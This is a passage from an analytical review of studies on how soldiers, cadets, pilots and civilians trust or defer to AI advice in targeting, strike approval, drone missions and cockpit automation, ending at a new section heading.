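Kahn and colleagues compared people who were at West Point with people who weren't. They did not train anyone in the study, and they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), fairly summarizes the researchers' hopes rather than their results.

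Their case for education is that cadets are taught about AI and high-stakes decision-making, know more about AI than the public, and make fewer of the errors that such instruction should prevent. They add that cadets start further along the 2022 curve, past the point where a little knowledge is dangerous. But the average cadet had an AI background score of 0.41, and the equation for that curve peaks at 0.42. The comparison is rough because Kahn and colleagues calculated the score somewhat differently in 2025, but if anything the equation implies that cadets would be unusually likely to switch.

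The statistical model doesn't support an explanation based on AI knowledge either. Being a cadet still reduced the odds of following wrong advice by about 60% after adjustment for age, sex, practice score, beliefs about AI and AI background. AI background itself had no clear effect. If West Point protected its cadets by teaching them about AI, and the background score captured what they learned, people with higher scores should have made fewer of these errors. The score may miss the useful part of the teaching, such as a habit of checking.

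Skill at the task is a simpler explanation. A cadet who can see that the wing tips are square has a reason to ignore an algorithm that gets them wrong, and in the 2022 survey, people who did well in practice switched their answers less. In the cadet study, practice scores did not clearly predict who followed wrong advice, but two effects may have cancelled out. Skilled people are less willing to abandon a right answer, but they start with more right answers, so wrong advice has more chances to mislead them.

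Research outside the military also suggests that experience with a task helps people resist bad advice about it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants made decisions about teaching. When the AI showed them a wrong label without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the online participants'. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on the same measure, so the tutors seem to have been better at dealing with the advice.

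The cadets may also have tried harder than the public because telling friend from enemy is part of their chosen career, although they earned their small course credit for finishing, whatever their accuracy. The practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing, so the public's score of 52% suggests that many people either didn't understand the instructions or didn't bother. Motivation can make a large difference. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who were rewarded for accuracy asked for AI advice less, overrode it more often and gave more accurate answers.

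The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the aircraft had not changed and the average person still knows little about AI. Yet they attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. By 2025 most students had probably seen a chatbot confidently state something false, and civilians of the same age might have been just as suspicious of the algorithm if they had taken the test that year. The public sample also came from nine countries.

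Whatever the reason, the cadets behaved differently from the public, which undermines the 2022 study's assumption that the public could stand in for the military personnel who would do this kind of work.

To test the effect of education directly, researchers could give an AI course to a randomly chosen half of a year's cadets and then set both halves the task. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training, better design and better procedures can reduce automation bias. But training can also have side effects. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants took a tutorial that corrected their mistakes and explained the right answers. It made their views of their own ability more accurate, but those who had underrated themselves then used the AI's advice significantly worse, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI.

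Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A sergeant who left school at 18 and learned a targeting program from a colleague might behave more like the public, or experience with real sensors might make him more careful than the cadets. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants and older officers.

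The cadets' low rate of automation bias may not carry over to a reliable system either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The cadets had only ten rounds with advisers that were wrong half the time. The design also left out errors of omission. The cadets gave their own answer before hearing any advice, so they could always compare the two, whereas an operator who sees the machine's label and the aircraft at the same moment has no earlier answer to compare with the label.

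## Simulated decisions to shoot or strike

In the West Point task, a cadet who followed wrong advice only mislabelled an aircraft. Other researchers have given people a machine's advice and asked them to decide whether to fire or who should die. The machine never fired by itself, so all of these experiments concern decision support.

The results of three simulation studies seem to contradict each other. Australian trainee officers appeared to ignore the machine. Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when AI supplied the intelligence than when people did. In the third study, civilians reversed most of their decisions about whether to kill when a robot disagreed with them.

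### A rifle, a camera and a label

The Australian trainees who guarded the simulated checkpoint took part in August and September 2024, 54 in a first round and 27 others in a second. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, six from each of two series. In the first series, a person in military or civilian clothes leaves the cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the second, a man or a woman walks past a member of the patrol and produces a gun or a phone. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none. The researchers made the labels themselves, imitating a commercial product called Athena AI. They counted it as correct to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and to hold fire on everyone else.

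Labels made no significant difference in the first round. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed them, so they darkened and blurred it for the second round. The trainees then made more mistakes, but the labels still made no significant difference:

| Label | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
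| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The researchers present these figures as results for the first series alone. But they average out to the scores for all the clips, 77.6% and 69.4%, so they almost certainly cover both series.)

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will heed the machine, without considering that they might ignore it. Optimists expect soldiers to make fewer mistakes as a result, while pessimists expect them to stop thinking.

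The experiment is too small to show that labels have no effect. Over both rounds, trainees decided correctly in 75.5% of clips with correct labels and 74.7% of clips with wrong ones. There were only about 324 clips of each kind, so by a rough calculation the true effect of a correct label could be anything from a loss of six percentage points to a gain of seven. The blurred round was meant to test whether people rely on labels more when they can't see well, but its range, from a loss of 15 points to a gain of nine, is too wide to tell.

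Averaging over all the clips could also hide an effect on the hard ones, where it matters most. Trainees made few mistakes in the second series, so there were few for the labels to prevent. The hard clips were those with the camera, which had an unusual shape, and only about 54 of those had a correct label in the first round. If correct labels had reduced the share of camera carriers who were shot from 68% to 53%, there would probably have been too few of those clips to detect the difference.

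The labels, like the advice at West Point, were wrong about half the time (about four of the eight each trainee saw), so trainees had good reason to ignore them. The experiment is weak evidence of how the same trainees would treat software that is right 95% of the time, and the researchers suggest setting reliability at 80% in future work.

### Who the trainees shot

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that trainees were correct more often when they should have held fire (96.1% in clear footage) than when they should have fired (68.9%). They conclude that the trainees tended to hesitate before firing, but their other results suggest the opposite.

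In the researchers' statistical model, a trainee watching clear footage of someone in military clothing with a wrong label makes the right decision 94% of the time if the person has a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person has a camera. This means about 68% shot the person with the camera in clear footage, and about 80% did in blurred footage. In the second series, 14% shot the person with the phone in clear footage and 26% did in blurred footage.

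The two sets of numbers are consistent if the percentages are grouped by what trainees chose to do, rather than by what they should have done. On that reading, 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire were correct, as were 68.9% of their decisions to shoot. Shooting was correct in half the clips, so if the percentages were grouped by the correct decision, the overall score would be 82.5%, halfway between them. The actual score was 77.6%, which fits the first reading if trainees fired in about 68% of the clips. They would then have shot about four in ten of the people who posed no threat, and failed to shoot no more than about one in 20 of those who did pose one. In blurred footage, they would have shot about half of the harmless people.

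The trainees were too ready to fire, at least on the person with the camera, but most of them held fire on people with phones, so they weren't eager to shoot in general. They probably mistook the camera for a rifle, as the researchers also suggest. This matters for design because Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say AI detection systems must account for the trainees' hesitation, and an engineer who took that to mean gunners need encouragement to fire would make the problem worse.

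After each clip, trainees said whether they felt they had decided correctly. They were somewhat more confident when they were right, but still very confident when they were wrong, and they were more confident in the blurred round than in the clear one. Those who most needed the label "camera" were therefore unlikely to feel they needed help.

A human was in the loop in these clips, and most of the people carrying cameras were shot. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless take the trainees' reliance on their own judgment as support for keeping a human in the loop of autonomous weapons. A gun could instead fire only when the gunner and the software both identified a weapon. If the software was right 95% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the gunner's, the share of camera carriers shot would fall from 68% to about 3%, while the share of riflemen shot would fall only from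 94% to 89%. The benefit would be smaller if a camera lens looked like a weapon to both the gunner and the software.

### Trust after the first mistake

In written comments after the experiment, many trainees said they stopped trusting the software once they noticed it make a mistake. Four of the eight labels were wrong and the order was random, so 93% of trainees would have seen at least one wrong label by their third. If these comments are accurate, most of the experiment measured how people treat software they already distrust.

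Dobos and colleagues cite an experiment on trust in algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when avoiding them is a mistake. The Australian trainees had good reason to avoid the labels, which were unreliable. A trainee who gave up on them after one error was right, but had little evidence. Doing the same with software that errs once in 200 labels would be a serious mistake.

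Some of the software's apparent mistakes may also have been the trainees' own. Someone who takes a camera for a rifle and then sees the label "camera" will think the software has failed. After each clip, trainees rated how the labels had affected their decision. In clear footage, 19% of the answers about correct labels described a negative effect, which the researchers attribute to trainees who had misread the scene. In blurred footage, the share was 24.5%. An operator who misreads a scene can therefore lose trust in software that labelled it correctly. The trainees could not discover such errors because nobody told them afterwards what the person had been holding.

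Trainees evidently felt that correct labels mattered more when they could not see well, though their decisions showed no measurable change. In clear footage, about half of their answers about correct labels reported no effect on the decision, and 29% reported a positive effect. In blurred footage, about 38% reported no effect, and 38% reported a positive one.

The comments also do not establish when trust fell, or by how much. The researchers showed the clips in random order, so they could compare how closely each trainee followed the labels before and after the first wrong one. They acknowledge that the experiment did not fully explore how early errors affect later behaviour. Few labels came before the first error, so a larger experiment to test this would have to begin with a long run of correct ones.

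Dobos and colleagues offer two other explanations for the null result. The researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them from the start. People also tend to prefer their own eyes to an unfamiliar program. The trainees also had time to look, and some complained that the clips felt too slow and lacked urgency, and that the enemy was always obvious. A gunner with two seconds to decide might use the label because he has no time to check the target himself.

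Of the 81 trainees, ten had operated a remote weapon and four had combat experience, while 68 had played shooting games.

### Approving strikes in Israel

An officer who approves an air strike often sees only a summary of intelligence about the target, and has to decide whether to believe whoever compiled it. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied that decision in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan, in which military personnel would assess intelligence about targets, provided by either AI or human analysts, in simulated scenarios. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's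 limits and about who is accountable for its errors.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. His summary does not give the size of the gap.

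This study is the best evidence so far on how soldiers respond to a realistic targeting aid. It had 25 times as many participants as the Australian one, all of them military, and its interface closely copied a system in use. Some participants received their intelligence from people instead, a comparison that most studies of automation bias lack. Without it, a researcher who sees officers approve 80% of a machine's targets can't tell whether they are deferring to the machine or would approve just as many targets suggested by people.

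The gap could widen at high collateral damage even if officers dislike machines no more in grave cases than in others. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right about 95% of targets and the software about 85%. If few people would die, he considers a wrongful strike as bad as a missed target, so he approves any target he is more than 50% sure of, whether the analysts or the software identified it. If many civilians would die, his beliefs about accuracy are the same, but he considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed target, so he needs to be 90% sure and approves only the analysts' target.

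The participants' caution counts as algorithm aversion only if the software was as good as the analysts. Researchers can make the two equally good in an experiment, but in practice an officer may have good reason to expect more errors from a new program than from an analyst he has known for years. He may also want somebody to share the blame if the strike goes wrong.

### What an approval rate leaves out

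"No automation bias" in this study means that participants did not approve more strikes when AI recommended them than when people did. Participants could still have followed much wrong advice. For example, an officer who approves 90% of the wrong targets suggested by analysts and 80% of those suggested by software shows relative aversion to the software, even though he approves most of its wrong targets.

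A lower approval rate can also come from two very different kinds of checking. Take 1,000 recommendations from software that is right 90% of the time, and two officers who each reject 200 of them:

- The first rejects at random because he dislikes the software. He stops 20 of the 100 wrong strikes and 180 of the 900 right ones. One in ten of the strikes he approves is still wrong.
- The second reads the intelligence closely. He stops 80 wrong strikes and 120 right ones. Of the 800 strikes he approves, 20 are wrong, or one in 40.

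Both officers approve 80% of the software's targets, but only the second has effective control over them. The published finding compares two sources of intelligence, so it can't show which officer the participants resembled.

The same doubt applies to the second main result of *Black Box Warfare*. According to Shereshevsky, the gap between AI and human sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract on Schneier on Security makes the more cautious claim that "explainable AI" features, which show a user what a recommendation is based on, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

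Approval of AI targets could have risen because participants recognised good targets they would otherwise have turned down, or because a list of facts made every target look well founded. Suppose the screen shows an officer that a man's phone has called a militant commander six times. The officer can then ask whether the man is the commander's brother, whereas "militant, 87%" alone would give him nothing to question. But if he doesn't ask, the calls will make him surer. Explanations help him control the strike only if they contain the clue that something is wrong and he has time to look for it.

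Research in business also gives reason for caution. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a company that owns several fashion brands, in which Kate Kellogg tested the common assumption that people trust a model more when they can see how it reaches its recommendations. She found that this isn't always true.

Approval rates can also fall while the number of strikes rises. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts find 100 targets a year, and an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approve 90% of the analysts' targets and 45% of the system's, they approve 90 strikes a year from the analysts and more than 8,000 from the system. A survey experiment also does not reproduce the long queue of targets that some officers would face. Participants may have taken more care over one hypothetical strike than an officer takes over the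 fortieth of the day, and media reports about targeting in Gaza describe much less care.

### When a robot disagrees

The strongest evidence of deference comes from people outside the armed forces. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people from a university and then with 423 people online. Each of the 12 rounds had these steps:

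1. Eight grey images of possible destinations flash by, each for 0.65 seconds. Four carry a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies.
2. One of the images comes back without its symbol, and the participant decides whether it had shown enemies or civilians.
3. A robot gives its own opinion, which agrees with the participant half the time, at random.
4. The participant can keep or reverse the identification, and then either fires a missile or withdraws.

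Participants never learned who had been right. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and most took the task seriously.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. They reversed their decision to fire or withdraw 62% and 67% of the time, respectively. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the first experiment, they had identified 72% of the images correctly by themselves, but after a disagreement only 54% of their answers were correct. In the second, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

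Some of these reversals corrected mistakes. If people started out equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, the figures for the first experiment imply that participants gave up about 72% of the wrong answers that the robot contradicted and about 53% of the right ones. They therefore had some sense of when they were wrong. But they gave up right answers far more often than people did in the aircraft task, where, by rough estimates, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 10% of their right answers and the public about 35%.

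Participants answered before they saw the recommendation, yet they abandoned their answer more often than not. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request, might reduce overtrust. Deliberating might help more than answering quickly, but these participants had little to deliberate about because the symbol was no longer visible.

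The robot's physical presence and human likeness made little difference, so a soldier could follow software without regarding it as a comrade. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure projected on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed their identifications 68% of the time with an expressive humanoid and 65% with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box.

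Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions to match it. In the online experiment, people also rated how well they and the robot could do the task, and gave the robot 3.8 out of 5 and themselves 2.9. Those who saw a bigger gap in the robot's favour deferred to it more. The robot was only guessing, so this is some of the most direct evidence available that a mistaken belief about what a machine can do leads people to follow it. However, participants rated the robot's intelligence after the mission, and someone who had just followed it 12 times may have rated it as intelligent to justify having done so.

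Understandably, the participants did not notice that the robot was guessing. A robot that is right 95% of the time would disagree with someone who is right 72% of the time in about 30% of rounds, or about four out of 12. A guessing robot would disagree in half of them, or about six. Someone who thinks he is guessing himself would expect six disagreements with any robot, however accurate.

### Moral advice to cadets

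Cadets can also change their minds on a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a written dilemma with five options, which ranged from sacrificing all of an army's soldiers to save all the civilians, with six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with four million deaths.

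The assistant first advised the cadets to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for those advised by the robot (20 of 41) as for those advised by the human (ten of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Of all 62 cadets, about a third finished more protective of civilians than they began, and only one finished less protective.

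These changes don't show that the cadets trusted the robot's judgment. The advice came with a reason, and a cadet can agree that fewer deaths are better regardless of who says so. Hardly any wrote that they were just following the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Every cadet received advice, so the study also can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of being asked the same hard question again. Because the dilemma has no correct answer, a changed decision can't be classified as overtrust.

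### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the Australian trainees and the participants in the drone mission is explained by what they could check. The trainees could watch the person on the screen until they fired, while the drone participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished after 0.65 seconds. In the drone mission, people who kept their answer after a disagreement had initially been about 66% confident, compared with about 49% for those who reversed it. People seem to take advice when they feel unsure, whether or not they are wrong. The trainees who shot someone holding a camera needed advice as much as anyone in the drone mission, but they didn't feel unsure.

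Feedback probably mattered too. Trainees knew the software had failed when they could see that an object labeled "gun" was a phone. The robot in the drone mission was wrong just as often, but the operators never saw evidence of its errors. An intelligence officer is usually in a position more like the drone operator's, because he may learn only much later, or never, who was in the building.

Warnings are a weaker explanation. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees may have ignored the labels because they were told about possible errors. But people followed the robot even though it introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the final decision was theirs. People can't work out from a general warning that a machine can err which of its opinions to doubt.

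Shereshevsky suggests that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, but participants in the drone mission deferred to the robot even after a reminder that children could die. The direction of the advice may explain part of this apparent conflict. In the Israeli study, distrust of the AI and reluctance to kill were both reasons to refuse to strike. In the drone mission, the robot sometimes advised against killing, and defying it could mean firing a missile at people it had called civilians. Participants were less likely to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they too were more reluctant to follow a machine when it recommended killing, though most still followed it when it disagreed with them.

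The studies also measure deference against different standards. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so some of what they call overtrust in AI may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. Tossell and colleagues found that a robot and a human influenced cadets equally. If a human stranger would also have led the drone operators to change 60% of their answers, the drone mission and the Israeli study could both be right, since people could follow machines too often but follow other people even more often.

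Military training may account for some of the difference, but these studies didn't give soldiers and civilians the same task. The Australian and American cadets were young, and most had no combat experience, while Israeli personnel may have served in a war in which their own army used such systems. Researchers could test the effect of training by giving the drone mission to soldiers, with a human adviser for half of them. They could also show the camera clips to civilians, using labels that are right 95% of the time.

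## Trials with soldiers and pilots using real systems

People who work with a machine for weeks learn things they could not learn from a video clip, such as how often it breaks. Few studies have tracked soldiers' beliefs as they gain this kind of experience. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most defence researchers were trying to make the systems more transparent and reliable.

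Much of the limited evidence comes from pilots, and the machine with the longest record is a safety system rather than a weapon.

### Armed drones and a four-legged robot

In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust in AI, and the Army's Armaments Center took on the part that deals with weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how they collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

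- In a table-top exercise, 13 soldiers planned attacks, first without robots and then with armed drones and armed four-legged robots.
- Ten soldiers with long experience of such systems handled four kinds of drone, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures.
- In a virtual environment, 26 soldiers used an armed drone and an armed robot.
- In mock battles over three weeks, by day and by night, 18 soldiers used new equipment with simulated munitions.
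- In platoon exercises, 23 soldiers used the robot and AI planning software.
- At a live-fire event, 18 soldiers dropped training rounds from a drone and six others trained with the armed robot.

The researchers describe these weapons as having potential autonomous capabilities, so the soldiers were not necessarily using autonomous weapons.

Eleven members of one platoon filled in a trust questionnaire four times: before they trained on the armed drone, after training, after missions as a platoon and after missions as a company. Repeating the questionnaire is a good way to find out how experience changes beliefs. But the paper is an overview of methods, written before the analysis was finished, and it gives no trust scores.

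The questionnaire also needs more work. Existing questionnaires came mostly from research on civilians, so the researchers wrote their own with help from experts at West Point. It compares the machine with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as staying hidden, covering a flank and not shooting its own side. They used factor analysis to find groups of questions that people answered in similar ways. One group concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, another whether it was dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. A fourth had positive statements about trust that counted in the wrong direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions covered two things at once.

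At the live-fire event, three groups of soldiers used the drone with different levels of success, which could have shown whether soldiers trust a drone more when it performs better. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. These failures suggest that soldiers who had told the same researchers they worried about malfunctions were right to be concerned.

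A soldier who watches a drone break learns that it is fragile, but not whether its software can tell a rifle from a camera. He may assume that a drone with weak motors also has poor software or, once engineers have fixed the motors, that the weapon is reliable in every respect. Dropping training rounds on stationary targets would not have corrected either mistake.

### A machine that takes the controls

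F-16 pilots have flown for years with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control without their approval when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots are in a similar position to a human on the loop because they can switch the system off in advance or cancel the manoeuvre, though it is neither an autonomous weapon nor a decision-support system.

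Pilots at first disliked the Air Force's collision avoidance system. *Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a presentation for air-safety investigators, describes their "fierce resistance" to it, although it could save their lives. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that acceptance was a concern because the system takes control away from the pilot, and that pilots wanted above all to avoid interference during a mission.

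The designers therefore ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. This makes sense if a pilot who finds the system annoying will switch it off. To find out how late the system should act, they had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The system could then act after that point but while the aircraft could still clear the ground.

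Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what had shaped their trust. The most important factor was that the system avoided false alarms, and the pilots became much more accepting once their worries about these had eased. It also helped that they had seen the system work reliably in tests and that it pulled up the way they had trained to. Two arrowheads on their display moved together as it was about to act, so they could anticipate it. The findings rest on the pilots' recollections, not on ratings from before and after they flew with the system.

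Rescues in service then gave other pilots a reason to trust Auto-GCAS. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first rescue, of an F-16 in Syria. ASASI's presentation, with slides from 2017, reports four rescues, and *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, reports 12, with 13 pilots saved. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the first year of the study, F-16 pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Their trust drew on its record of saving lives, and they kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism.

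Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model to Integration of the Automatic Ground*, analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots from shortly after the system entered service. Only about 12% had experienced an activation. The rest had to rely on training, the system's reputation and colleagues' stories, as soldiers do with a weapon they have never seen fire.

Unnecessary activations seem to have done little harm to the system's reputation, which Ho and colleagues had not expected. A test pilot told Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, that there were few of them, mostly in close formation or steep dives, and that they were "easily paddled off when recognized", meaning that the pilot cancels them with a switch. Some pilots blamed faults on the hardware rather than on the system. They may have been right, but a pilot who always blames the hardware will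 never learn that the software is bad, and neither will a gunner who blames every wrong label on a dirty lens.

Lyons and colleagues also worried about overtrust. A pilot who believes the system will always save him might fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground he can go. Ho and colleagues later found that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly. The designers intended the system to prevent up to 98% of crashes of the kinds that had happened before. If it prevented 98%, pilots would have to get into this kind of danger 50 times as often for as many to die as without the system. A smaller increase would be enough if reckless flying also led to crashes the system cannot prevent.

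Much of this success may not carry over to weapons. A pilot who regains consciousness in the air knows that the system worked, but a gunner may never find out whether the man he shot was armed. The pilot also has a very strong reason to judge the system correctly because his own life depends on it, whereas somebody else may die when a gunner trusts wrong labels.

### Supervising software in a dogfight

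In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, software flew combat manoeuvres while a pilot supervised. Unlike the collision system, which acts for a few seconds, this software could control the aircraft throughout a dogfight. Breaking Defense (2024) describes the programme's aim as increasing people's trust in autonomous platforms, which is different from matching that trust to what the platforms can do.

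Pilots had reasons to expect both good and bad performance from AI. Javorsek (2022) notes in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* that an AI had beaten a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulated dogfights, but that the Air Force had flown real aircraft with such software for very few hours.

He outlines a way to measure trust without asking pilots about it. The pilot has to command a wider mission while the software fights the dogfight, and an eye tracker in the pilot's helmet records where he looks. If he trusts the software, he should be able to concentrate on the mission, and if he doesn't, he will keep checking the dogfight. DARPA (2023) reports that test pilots flew many such flights in L-29 training jets, with sensors recording their physical responses.

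In one series of live flights, nine pilots each supervised software through nine combat scenarios while managing a mission. The researchers measured how often pilots took control, how often they checked on the software and how hard they were working. These measures agreed with the pilots' own ratings of trust, but the researchers could not say whether a given level of trust was too high, too low or about right.

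A pilot may rarely look at the software because he has good evidence that it is reliable, or because he is too busy. Slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, propose comparing pilots' trust with a separate assessment based on how the software has performed in similar situations.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention. They used real flights but simulated the software's control of the aircraft. With the aid, pilots did their other tasks better, had a lower workload and trusted the software more. The extra trust was an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the software too little before, as is also true of training that raises cadets' trust.

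In DARPA's best-known trials, the X-62A, a modified F-16, flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights in which the safety pilots on board never had to take over. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if pilots needed to take over in 13% of flights, there would still be a 5% chance of 21 flights without a takeover. Javorsek cites an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver, and suggests turning whole squadrons into test aircraft to gather thousands of flying hours.

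The software also kept changing. Breaking Defense reports that the team sometimes revised it within a day. A pilot who flew with it on Monday could therefore be supervising a different version on Wednesday, perhaps with new faults. That experience would still help, but less than 20 hours with one unchanging version.

### Good and bad advice in the cockpit

Simulators let researchers make software fail at planned times, which would be dangerous in flight. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 experienced military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator with four drone wingmen. Decision-support software combined the drones' sensor readings into a score for each of five possible enemy air-defence sites, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Some scores were misleading,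 so a decoy could look like a real target. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during four missions. Trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions that began with correct recommendations and 2.4 in the two that began with wrong ones. In the missions that began with wrong recommendations, participants followed the recommendations less but still identified fewer targets correctly. They did not catch all the errors, although they could open each drone's own readings to check the score.

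Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly shift it. If so, a soldier whose robot works well in its first week might keep trusting it after it gets worse. But someone who had no such bias, and simply reported what share of the recommendations had been right so far, would give similar answers:

| Recommendations in the mission | Share right overall | Average of "share right so far" |
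|---|---|---|
| Five right | 100% | 100% |
| Three right, then two wrong | 60% | 87% |
| Three wrong, then two right | 40% | 13% |
| Five wrong | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes one rating after each of the five results. Early results count more in this average because they are part of every later rating. Two recommendations are also too few to show whether people would eventually have changed their minds. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE, a simulation and training company, which paid for the study.

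Lyons has also tested whether one drone's poor performance lowers a pilot's opinion of the others. In PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, he says his team found no evidence that fighter pilots' bad experiences with one technology affected their view of similar ones, though he wants others to repeat the study. The finding is encouraging for calibration, since a pilot who can single out the faulty drone doesn't need to ignore the rest. But if all the drones run the same faulty software, the pilot should doubt them all.

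By contrast, when researchers gave 22 drone operators a hypothetical target-identification system with either high or low reliability, the two groups did not differ in trust. *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)* analyses situations in which French fighter pilots trusted route-finding software too much or too little.

Trust may not affect how much pilots use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 serving military aviators perform several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept its prompts when their workload was high, and more likely to switch it on themselves for tasks that kept changing, such as tracking.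 With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Still, a crew's workload may predict whether they will rely on a machine better than a trust questionnaire does.

### When experience improves judgment

The F-16 pilots at first resisted the collision-avoidance system but came to trust it, and its record of rescues suggests they were right to. This partly supports the assumption, common among officials and engineers, that soldiers will learn to trust a machine the right amount if they use it enough. However, the system had been in development since at least 1983, and its designers had removed most of the false alarms before ordinary pilots flew with it. Pilots who had used an early, unreliable version might have learned to switch it off.

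Experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose a gun's software mislabels one person in 200, and a soldier watches it label 100 people in training. There is a 61% chance that he will see no mistakes. If it mislabelled one person in 20, the chance would be less than 1%. Training would therefore expose software that errs often, but it would hardly help him distinguish software that errs once in 200 labels from software that errs once in 20,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake at the rate of one in 200, he would have to watch about 600 labels and know the right answer each time.

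Trainers could add mistakes on purpose so that soldiers learn to recognize them. But if the software gets one label in ten wrong during training, soldiers may expect the same in the field and veto too often. Trainers would also have to tell soldiers the real error rate, and the soldiers would have to believe it over their own experience.

The people in these trials may also be better supervisors than the soldiers who will use the weapons. Finding faults is part of a test pilot's job, and a safety pilot on an experimental flight knows that the software might fail and that others are watching him. A sentry who has spent two hundred quiet nights with an armed robot has neither reason to stay alert. Of the systems discussed here, the collision system comes closest to testing the effects of such long familiarity, and even its pilots, who had good reason to be careful, might have started to fly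 differently because of a display cue.

Soldiers' experience with a system can also go out of date. If the software performs worse in snow, or after an enemy learns how to fool it, the soldiers who have used it longest may be the slowest to doubt it.

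## Accident investigations and reports from current wars

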